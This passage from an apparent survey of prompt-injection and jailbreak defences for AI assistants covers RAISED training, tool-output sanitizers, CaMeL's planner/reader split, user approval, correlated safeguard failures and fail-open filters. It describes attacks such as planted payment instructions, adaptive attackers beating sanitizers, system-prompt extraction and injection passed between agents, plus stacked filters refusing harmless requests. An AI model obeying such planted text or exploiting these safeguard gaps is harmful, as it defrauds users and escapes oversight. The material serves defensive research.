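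A copy of the model then trains on these records, sometimes with the planted instructions and sometimes without. In both cases its target is the original model's next-token probabilities on the clean version. The training reduces

D = the sum over possible next tokens v of q(v) × ln[q(v) / p(v)]

where q(v) is the probability the original model gave to token v on the clean text, and p(v) is the probability the copy gives it now. D is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

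For example, the original model might give a 95% probability to starting a payment to the plumber and 5% to everything else. The copy might give that payment only 40% when the stranger's text is present. D is then 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60), or about 0.70. If training raises the 40% to 90%, D falls to about 0.02.

The copy also trains on clean records, which pushes it to keep its original behavior. On a set of ordinary questions, a copy trained this way had the same most likely next token as the original at 99.3% of positions.

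The main results come from AgentDojo, a static test with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat services. Testers run the tasks with and without planted instructions. The attack success rate here is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker's goal was reached. These are the figures for Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small model:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
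|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% |
| Separate injection detector | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

RAISED stopped about as many attacks as SecAlign++ and reduced task completion less. The difference in task completion was larger on AgentDyn, a test whose tasks require the agent to follow some of the instructions it finds. The model completed 61.7% of AgentDyn tasks without a defense, 60.0% with RAISED and 45.6% with SecAlign++.

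RAISED's advantage may be smaller on models that already resist injections better. On Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded on 5.8% of AgentDojo cases without any defence, and both RAISED and simple spotlighting reduced this to 0.9%. Marking did nothing useful for Gemma, but it seems to help a model that already distinguishes text by its source. Dhouib and colleagues have not tried RAISED on the largest models.

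A 1% rate also offers less protection than it may appear to. If that rate held in practice, a stranger who sent the same email to 10,000 people with such assistants would still receive about 100 payments.

A determined attacker would also revise the email after each failure. Dhouib and colleagues tried to test this with an existing program that learns from successful injections to write better ones. Against most combinations of model and defence, none of its injections succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They did not treat this as evidence that the defences work, since failing to train one attacker does not show that a better one would fail. They restrict their claims to fixed attacks and write that robustness to adaptive ones "remains an open question".

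### Filters between the model and its tools

A developer or operator can leave the main model unchanged and filter the text it receives and sends. In October 2025, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested two such filters in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to remove suspected instructions, and the Minimizer removes unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to its tools. In the invoice example, the Sanitizer would try to delete the stranger's hidden text and keep the rest of the morning's post.

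With GPT-4o as the agent, the Sanitizer alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7% to zero. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 83.0% to 74.1% when there was no attack, but rose from 50.0% to 69.2% under attack. Adding the Minimizer did not improve security further on this test, and it made the agent less useful because the Minimizer sometimes removed information the task needed.

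Bhagwatkar and colleagues treated the perfect score as a reason to doubt the tests. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaced the amounts on a bill the agent was meant to pay, making the task impossible. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate of attacks on an undefended agent fell from about 70% to 9.25%. They also considered the planted instructions in all these tests too easy to spot.

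They then made the attacks harder, ending with an automated attacker that had information about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds. On AgentDojo's tasks set in the chat service Slack, 30% of attacks now got past the Sanitizer. This is unsurprising, because the Sanitizer is a language model that has to process the attacker's text. Nasr and colleagues (2025) likewise broke twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

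### Giving the assistant less to misuse

The operator's simplest precaution is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access its job requires. For instance, an assistant that only summarises email doesn't need a payment tool.

The invoice assistant does have to pay people, so the operator has to limit what the payment tool can do. For example, the payment software could accept requests only for payees the user has saved, and only up to £500 a day. The stranger's account isn't saved, so the payment fails even if the model attempts it. This is somewhat inconvenient for users, because someone who hires a new plumber has to add the account by hand.

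The spending limit has to be in the payment software. If the operator only writes "never pay more than £500" in the system prompt, the model will probably follow the instruction, but it might not.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared checks in code with defences that rely on the model. They put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model then tried to extract them over up to 500 rounds. In each round it sent ten prompts and used the replies to revise those that had come closest. The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks in all.

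They scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for every secret it contained and smaller amounts for fragments of the system prompt. The undefended chatbot gave up everything within the first 25 rounds. The others lasted as follows:

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's text with fixed patterns and a second model | 39 |
| Rules against disclosure in the system prompt | 49 |
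| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated order of priority for instructions | 247 |
| Rules at both the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output check in code | Not in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Not in 500 rounds |

The output check is a few lines of ordinary code that compare each reply with the system prompt and block any reply that contains a passage from it. Deep and colleagues ran it three more times alone and three times with the other defences, using 5,000 attacks per run, and found no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so 15,000 appears to be the figure for each configuration.

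This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers detected leaks in nearly the same way as the check did. The check would block a reply that contained a secret word for word, but a reply that disclosed the secret in altered form would pass and also not be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses paraphrased and encoded secrets. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for this kind of testing.

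The "order of priority" defence was only a statement in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained to rank instructions. The ninth configuration combined every defence except the output check. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no reply scored above 0.1, which is too low to include a complete secret. The finding that every defence relying on the model eventually broke therefore applies to these defences used individually.

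An output check works well for known secrets, because the operator can list the passwords and customer numbers that must never appear, and the program only has to look for them. But nobody could list every sentence that would help someone build a bomb, or every misleading summary of an email. Payments are easier to check, because an account number is either on the list or not.

For passwords, Deep and colleagues also recommend an even simpler measure. The operator can store the password in the tool's own software and never show it to the model, so the model cannot disclose it in any form.

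### Separating the planning from the reading

A list of saved payees prevents only one kind of loss. The stranger's email might instead contain instructions to forward the user's mailbox or delete a contract, and the operator would need a separate rule for each. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which addresses the problem more generally by keeping the stranger's text away from the model that plans the assistant's actions.

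CaMeL uses two language models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed in 2023. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, the planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. Before anyone opens an email, it writes a complete program for the task. For the plumber, the program might be:

```
emails = read_email("today")
bill = reading_model("Find the plumber's account and amount", emails)
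send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. On the second line it calls the reading model, which reads the emails but has no tools. The reading model returns an account number and an amount. The interpreter stores these without showing them to the planning model.

The stranger's text therefore reaches only the reading model. It cannot add a line that forwards the mailbox, because the program is already finished, but it can still affect the values the reading model returns. If the deception works, the third line will send £900 to the stranger.

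CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their records, so an account number taken from an email stays marked as untrusted even if the program copies or reformats it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's rules and allows or denies the call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) gives a suitable rule for payments. Whenever a program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted text. Under this rule, the interpreter blocks the payment to the stranger.

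But it also refuses to pay the plumber, because the plumber's account number and the amount due came by email too. The operator can have the program take the account number from the user's saved payees, but the amount still has to come from the invoice. The operator could allow such payments up to £500 and ask the user about larger ones. A manipulated reading model could then make the user overpay the plumber, but the stranger would gain little from that.

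Tracking also helps with an attack that training hardly addresses. A forged invoice may contain no hidden instruction, just a false account number in the usual place. RAISED trains a model to act as it would if the planted instruction were absent, so it hardly helps when there is no such instruction. CaMeL still marks the account number as untrusted.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran a similar case in which an agent had to send a message to an address it found in an email. Planted text could not change the message's subject or body, and the address stayed marked as untrusted. They also found a gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which Peters-Gill and colleagues describe. A value can stay marked as trusted even though untrusted text decided whether the program would change it. The principle still holds, but it protects an operator only if the software applies it correctly.

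### What fixed plans cost

CaMeL makes agents noticeably less useful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a GPT-4o agent completed 53.6% of tasks with CaMeL and 83.0% without a defense. The comparison is approximate because they measured the undefended agent themselves but took CaMeL's score from its published results. They also found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the overhead of tracking data limits its use in agents that must respond quickly.

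Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These runs used no data rules like the one for payments, so an operator who adds such rules should expect a larger drop.

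Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to write the program before it reads any of the data. If a user says "read my landlord's email and do what it asks", the program can't be written in advance because its steps depend on what the email says.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presses this objection hardest. All 60 of its tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, as it might have to when a shop asks the customer to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. GPT-4o completed only 8% with a filter that chose its tools at the start, because the filter removed tools it needed later, and 7% with Progent, a system that adjusted permissions during the task.

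These figures show that fixed plans are useless for some work, but they don't measure how much of an assistant's work is like that. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need a change of plan, whereas by their count just 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. Otherwise the agents often stopped to ask, which might be the right thing to do in a real service.

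A planning model can allow for more surprises by writing a longer plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their plans included instructions for events such as a cookie notice appearing, and contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But every branch gives an attacker a choice to influence. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement could make the agent click through to the attacker's website without changing the plan.

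Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan, which is written as a program, before running any of it. The software maps every order in which the plan's steps could happen and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the violation to the planning model, which can write a better plan. For example, if an assistant planned to pay using an untrusted account number, the check would catch this before the assistant read any emails, and the assistant could use the saved payees instead. The check is conservative when a plan contains loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

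Peters-Gill and colleagues addressed a weakness that appears when agents delegate to each other. In their demonstration, every agent used CaMeL, and a coordinating agent had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary, which included planted text from a database, into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the instructions as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

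The remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack here even without CaMeL, which suggests that the attacks were too weak to show much about the newest models. The extra separation lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by 3.2 percentage points, in addition to the drop caused by CaMeL itself.

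An operator can also protect different tasks in different ways. The invoice assistant could rely only on its training when it reads and summarises, and switch to a fixed plan whenever money is involved. Ordinary code would have to enforce the switch, for instance by allowing payments only from a fixed plan, because instructions in the stranger's email could otherwise stop the model from switching.

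### Asking the user first

Users can often tell whether a payment is right when software can't, so a service can wait for the user's approval before a consequential action, such as paying a new account or deleting files. This works against any deception the user would notice, provided they review the action before approving it.

Many users don't closely check the actions they approve. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents, which write programs and run commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

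*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80, and the approval request gave them too little information in 31. For example, a request to run a script may show only the script's name, not what the script will do to the user's files.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because an attentive user would approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe. A blog post by Hyrax describes a more direct test, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The post is a second-hand account, but the decline is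 what one would expect if people pay less attention after approving many requests.

One option is to ask users for approval less often, but on larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, and infers that they read plans carefully. But users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the proposed design.

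The approval request can be more informative. A user may approve "Allow send_money?" by reflex, but "Pay £900 to an account you have never paid, using a number from an email that arrived today" gives them a reason to stop. Ordinary code should write that sentence from CaMeL's records or the bank's, because a manipulated model might write something reassuring.

A service can also decide whether to ask for approval based on how risky an action is. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no product that did this. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August, comes close. It uses a classifier to block dangerous commands and lets the agent carry on with the rest. In the test Hyrax describes, the classifier caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and missed 116. Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed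 manual review on every measure it tested, but this is the company's evidence about its own product. Blocking also still depends on a model's judgement, although that model is separate from the agent.

An agent needs to ask for approval less often if it works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxing suits a coding agent better than one that pays bills, because payments have to take effect outside the sandbox.

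When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, over half of the answers called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. The bank could make payments reversible for a while by holding the assistant's payments to new accounts until the evening and sending the user a list of them. Someone who had approved the stranger's £900 without reading could then still cancel it.

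## Whether several safeguards protect better than one

The developer and operator of the invoice assistant can combine training, filters and payment limits, so that one safeguard may stop what another misses. This is called defence in depth.

The usual argument for using several safeguards is that their miss rates multiply, which is correct if their misses are independent. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten would then let only one in a hundred past both. But if both miss the same attacks, ten in a hundred still get through, and the second filter adds no protection.

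### How overlap weakens protection

Suppose two safeguards check the same input and either can block it. If p1 and p2 are the shares of attacks they miss, the chance that both miss is

joint failure = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when a miss by one safeguard tells you nothing about the other, and positive when they tend to miss the same attacks. With p1 = p2 = 0.1, the square root is 0.09, so

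- if ρ = 0, joint failure is 0.01, or 1%
- if ρ = 0.5, joint failure is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%
- if ρ = 1, joint failure is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, or 10%

At ρ = 0.5, the second filter still stops nearly half of the attacks the first one misses. But an operator who multiplied the two miss rates would expect 1% of attacks to succeed, when the actual share is more than five times that.

Two filters can be this strongly correlated even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Say that one attack in ten is well disguised, and that each filter misses 73% of the disguised attacks and 3% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if the filters err independently within each group, both miss

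0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.03² = 0.054

or 5.4% of attacks, about the same as with ρ = 0.5.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found both low and high correlation among checks on what agents are about to do. The study tested a set of 174 fixed text patterns and language models acting as judges on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of them harmful, such as deleting a production database. The patterns missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent misses would have let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got through, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43.

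Yang also expresses such results as a number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint failure) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge was worth roughly a third of an independent one. Over all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the patterns with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Buying the second judge from a different company made little difference. When Yang paired a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with each of the other judges, the pairs came to about 1.3 layers.

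A safeguard's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. When Yang gave the pattern checker extra patterns for cloud services, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Fixed patterns are not a general solution, though. Their writers had tuned or corrected them using two of Yang's three collections of actions. On the third, which covered subjects the patterns weren't written for, the patterns missed 53% of harmful actions. On a collection from another research team, the patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No one in these tests tried to get around the patterns, and an attacker who knows them can write an action that none of them matches.

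### Seven safeguards against attackers who adapt

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested combinations of safeguards against attackers that adapted their prompts to those safeguards. The tests used two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Most of the comparisons below come from Vicuna, which is easier to manipulate.

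The seven safeguards work in different ways. A likelihood filter blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability, and an anomaly check looks for unusual tokens. A guard model, a text classifier with eight billion parameters, classifies both the request and the reply. Two probes examine the model's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. A priming prompt adds instructions that encourage refusal. An aggregator garbles several copies of the request, gets a reply to each and follows the majority.

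Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. Imagine a door with two locks:

- **Separate attacks.** Can a burglar who works on each lock alone, with different tools, open both? For safeguards, this asks whether an attacker can get the same forbidden answers past each one, using prompts tailored to it.
- **A shared prompt.** Does one key open both locks? This asks whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, which is what the formula for joint failure describes.
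- **The whole stack.** Can the burglar open the door? This asks how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, two safeguards may each fail against a prompt tailored to it that the other would catch, so they can look equally vulnerable when attacked separately and still protect well together.

Some requests are easier to get answered than others whatever the defence, so Alotaibi and Ahmed needed a baseline for the separate attacks. They ran the same attack three times against the unprotected model and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62 and varied by 0.094 from one comparison to another. For pairs of safeguards without the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, with the highest pair only 0.026 above the baseline average. The study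 therefore found no pair whose failures were measurably more or less correlated than the results of two runs of one attack with no safeguard.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, but this isn't strong evidence that the safeguards fail on different attacks. The guard failed only 3% of the time, and most of the others failed about 74% of the time. With rates that far apart, the correlation can't go much above 0.1 even if every attack that gets past the guard also gets past the other safeguard.

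The success rates help explain the result for the remaining pairs. The table shows the share of the 100 requests on which two kinds of attack succeeded, averaged over three runs. One attack used a program that evolved prompts by recombining sentences, and the other used a language model that rewrote its own prompts. The last column shows the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | Success of evolved prompts | Success of rewritten prompts | Harmless requests refused |
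|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Anomaly check | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Probe, middle layer | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Probe, early layer | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Priming prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Aggregator | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Five of the seven safeguards made almost no difference to the evolved prompts. Comparing two of these safeguards is much the same as comparing two runs without any, so it makes sense that the correlations match. In the shared-prompt test, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, and four of the seven also had little effect, letting at least 770 through to the model unchanged.

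The guard model and the priming prompt worked against different attacks. The guard model cut the success rate of evolved prompts from 0.74 to 0.03, but it cut that of the rewriting attack only from 0.22 to 0.19, even though the rewriting attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. The priming prompt was useless against evolved prompts but cut the success rate of rewritten ones from 0.22 to 0.07. A test using only evolved prompts would have made the guard model look like the only safeguard worth having.

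This is probably the study's best evidence for defence in depth. An operator who had tested only with evolved prompts would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt, which was the most effective safeguard against the other attack. However, the priming prompt also caused the most false refusals.

The results were less encouraging when the attacker faced all seven safeguards at once. Evolved prompts succeeded on 2.3% of requests, compared with 3.0% against the guard alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. Without the guard, the other six let through 57%. The best of those six let through 65% by itself, so the other five added some protection. But attacks on each of the six separately had suggested that together they would let through only 47%, the share of requests on which the attacker beat every one of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no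 pair did better than its stronger member alone.

They attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. An attack that involves random choices can fail on a request once and succeed the next time. Two runs against the unprotected model, each with a success rate of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on only

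0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667

of requests. Predicting a stack's strength from separate attacks would therefore credit two completely useless safeguards with stopping 7% of requests. The gaps for the four pairs were about that size, 7 to 9 percentage points. Whatever the cause, an operator who adds up separate test results will expect too much from the stack.

The numbers are probably a poor guide to current services. The two models are small and old, and the attacks were single messages rather than conversations or prompt injections. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, none of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded, so Alotaibi and Ahmed could not compare combinations that included the guard. They make no claim about the largest models. The finding that a safeguard's strength depends on the attack is more likely to apply to current services, because today's attackers can also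 change their methods. The advice to test the whole stack is also more likely to apply, since attackers face all the safeguards together.

### Why a probe and a classifier can still help each other

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported a more favourable result for a pair of safeguards that Anthropic uses. They used an activation probe and two text classifiers of different sizes to score about 7,000 attempts by human attackers, then compared how the three ranked the attempts from least to most suspicious. The rankings from the probe and the larger classifier were less similar than those from the two classifiers.

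Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the scores of the two classifiers helped only modestly. All three had learned from the same kind of examples, so the probe presumably adds more because it reads the model's activations instead of the text.

The measured gain is probably slightly too high, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight for each score using the same attempts they used to measure the gain. This can't have mattered much for the probe and the larger classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well. The 7,000 attempts were also fixed in advance, so no attacker was revising prompts to beat this combination.

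The January and August results are compatible because they address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe overlaps less with a classifier than another classifier does, but not that the probe and classifier are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards that stood out from the randomness of the attack, which doesn't rule out useful differences between safeguards.

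The safeguards also differed greatly in quality, and adding a safeguard that catches nothing doesn't help, however differently it works. Anthropic's probe alone missed only about 1.4% of the harmful attempts in the fixed set. Alotaibi and Ahmed's better probe caught 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the prompts that an attacker had adapted to it on Vicuna.

Together with Yang's test, this suggests that safeguards that examine different evidence complement each other against attacks written without knowledge of both. These results don't show how much of that benefit would remain against an attacker who adapts to the combination.

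### Checking the request and the reply

An operator who can't see a model's activations can still make two safeguards differ by placing one before the reply and the other after it. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji tested such a design in November 2026 in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. The first safeguard marks the user's text as data and adds a reminder of the safety rules. In the second, the same model reads only the reply, in a fresh context, and judges whether it is harmful. If it is, the service sends a refusal instead.

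They tried 300 harmful requests on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with an attacker that had ten attempts. These are the shares of requests on which the attack succeeded:

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
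| Marking only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Marking, reminder and reply check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The combined design had the lowest rate in every column, though its lead over the reminder alone on Llama (11.7% against 16.3%) could be due to chance. It was still far from secure, because it was defeated within ten attempts on 45% of the requests to Qwen.

Most of the improvement came from checking the reply. With fixed prompts on Qwen, marking alone let through 20.3% of attacks, and marking with the reminder let through 18.3%. Adding the reply check reduced this to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that marking and reminders both work only if the model keeps following an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The reply check doesn't depend on that instruction, but it works only if the model can recognise harm in its own writing.

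As evidence of the shared weakness, they report that 73% of the requests that beat marking on Qwen also beat the reminder. But about 60% would have done so by chance, because the attacker beat the reminder on 60.3% of all requests. With these figures, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.3. The attacker also adapted to each defence separately, so the overlap measures whether the same requests are vulnerable to both defences and can't show whether a single prompt would beat both.

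Bayoumi and colleagues had first tried paraphrasing and marking only the requests that a classifier flagged as risky. This would have spared most ordinary users the side effects. But the classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, so the model received them with no protection. Those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on this design, so the researchers dropped it and applied the protection to every request.

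The failure has to do with how the safeguards were connected. When either of two safeguards can block an attack, it has to get past both. When the second one runs only if the first raises an alarm, getting past the first is enough. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, the first arrangement lets through 1%, while the second lets through

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

or 19%, which is worse than either safeguard alone. Anthropic's cascade of a small and a large classifier has this structure too. In return for the added risk, a cascade refuses fewer harmless requests, because both stages have to make the same mistake.

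### How false refusals add up

Safeguards that can each block a request also add to one another's false refusals. If seven independent filters each block 1% of legitimate requests, the share that at least one of them blocks is

1 − 0.99^7 = 0.068

or 6.8%. On a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day, that is about 680,000 refusals. Overlap helps here, because the total would stay at 1% if all seven filters blocked the same requests.

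An operator can limit the total share of legitimate requests blocked by making each filter more lenient. For seven independent filters to block a combined 1% of legitimate requests, each could block only about 0.14%. Each filter would then miss more attacks than it did at 1%. Adding a filter therefore improves protection only if it catches more attacks than the others miss because they were loosened.

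Adding up the safeguards' separate refusal rates can also understate how many harmless requests they refuse together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven safeguards one at a time on Vicuna, at least one of them led to a refusal for 60 of 100 harmless requests. With all seven running together, the model refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to safeguards that change how the model replies, since a priming prompt and garbled copies of a request can together cause refusals that neither causes alone.

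Those 100 requests were harmless counterparts of the harmful ones, so the stack would refuse ordinary users less often. It refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts in a separate set, which was also chosen to test for excessive refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the filters with adjustable thresholds to block only about 1% of general instructions, but the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts. An operator should therefore measure false refusals on the requests its own users make.

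In Bayoumi and colleagues' test, the combined design raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The reply check accounted for only 16 of the 49 refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. It was also the more effective part of the design, at least against fixed prompts on Qwen. Using it with less marking might give a better balance, but this would need to be tested.

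### When a safeguard stops working

Filters sometimes go down. On 27 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported intermittent failures in the product's detection of unsafe topics. An operator that uses such a filter has to decide in advance what its service will do with a request that the filter can't check. The service can hold or refuse the request, which engineers call failing closed, or process it unchecked, which they call failing open.

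A supplier may make the choice for an operator. On the OpenAI models that businesses rent through Microsoft's Azure cloud, a request still completes if the content filter is down or takes too long, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the usual success code, but an error entry inside it records that the filter didn't run. Microsoft advises operators to check for this entry, since a program that checks only the success code would show the user an unfiltered reply.

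Letting a service run without its filter during breakdowns can help attackers even if breakdowns are rare. A filter that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. Most users won't ask for anything dangerous in those hours, but an attacker whose program sends one request an hour would send about nine requests a year while the filter was down. Breakdowns also may not be random, since a filter that is skipped when it takes too long may be skipped most often when somebody floods the service with traffic.

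If a service closes whenever a safeguard fails, adding safeguards makes it close more often. Suppose it needs seven filters, each working 99.9% of the time and failing independently. All seven will be working 99.3% of the time (0.999^7), so the service will be closed for about 61 hours a year, compared with about nine hours with one filter. That would be an annoyance for a shop's help desk, but for a service that people use for urgent medical questions, it could do more harm than the filters prevent.

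The choice should therefore depend on the harm each filter prevents. It makes sense to close the service when a filter for weapons of mass destruction is down, but to keep it running when only a filter for bad language is down. Often the operator can close just the affected part of the service. The invoice assistant could keep summarising emails while holding all payments until the filter is working again. A service could also switch to a less capable model, as Anthropic did with requests that its filters flagged as suspicious.

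If one safeguard breaks down, a second makes it safer to keep the service running, provided that it doesn't break down at the same time. Two safeguards can make different errors and still break down together. Yang's text patterns and AI judges missed different actions, but if both ran on the same server, one power cut would stop both. Conversely, two similar classifiers in different data centres are unlikely to be stopped by the same power cut, but a clever prompt that gets past one is likely to get past the other.

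The unavailable component can also be a human reviewer. One of the judges in Yang's test referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. The judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if those referrals count as catches, but 9.8% if nobody is there to review them and the service lets them through. An operator that relies on human review therefore needs a rule for nights and weekends. Holding each referred action until somebody has looked at it is the equivalent of failing closed.

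No such rule helps if a safeguard was never connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The company had released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The gap was in contractors' traffic rather than the public service, but it could occur in any service with more than one access route. A filter that receives no traffic doesn't time out or return an error, so the operator has to check that traffic is reaching it.

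## Monitoring the service and repairing it after release

The records that show whether a filter is receiving traffic also let an operator look at many exchanges together. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can't distinguish a novelist who requests one flirtatious message from a swindler who requests four hundred in separate conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, mentions a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. Almost any single message from such an app would look harmless, but hundreds written through one account in a dozen invented voices would look suspicious.

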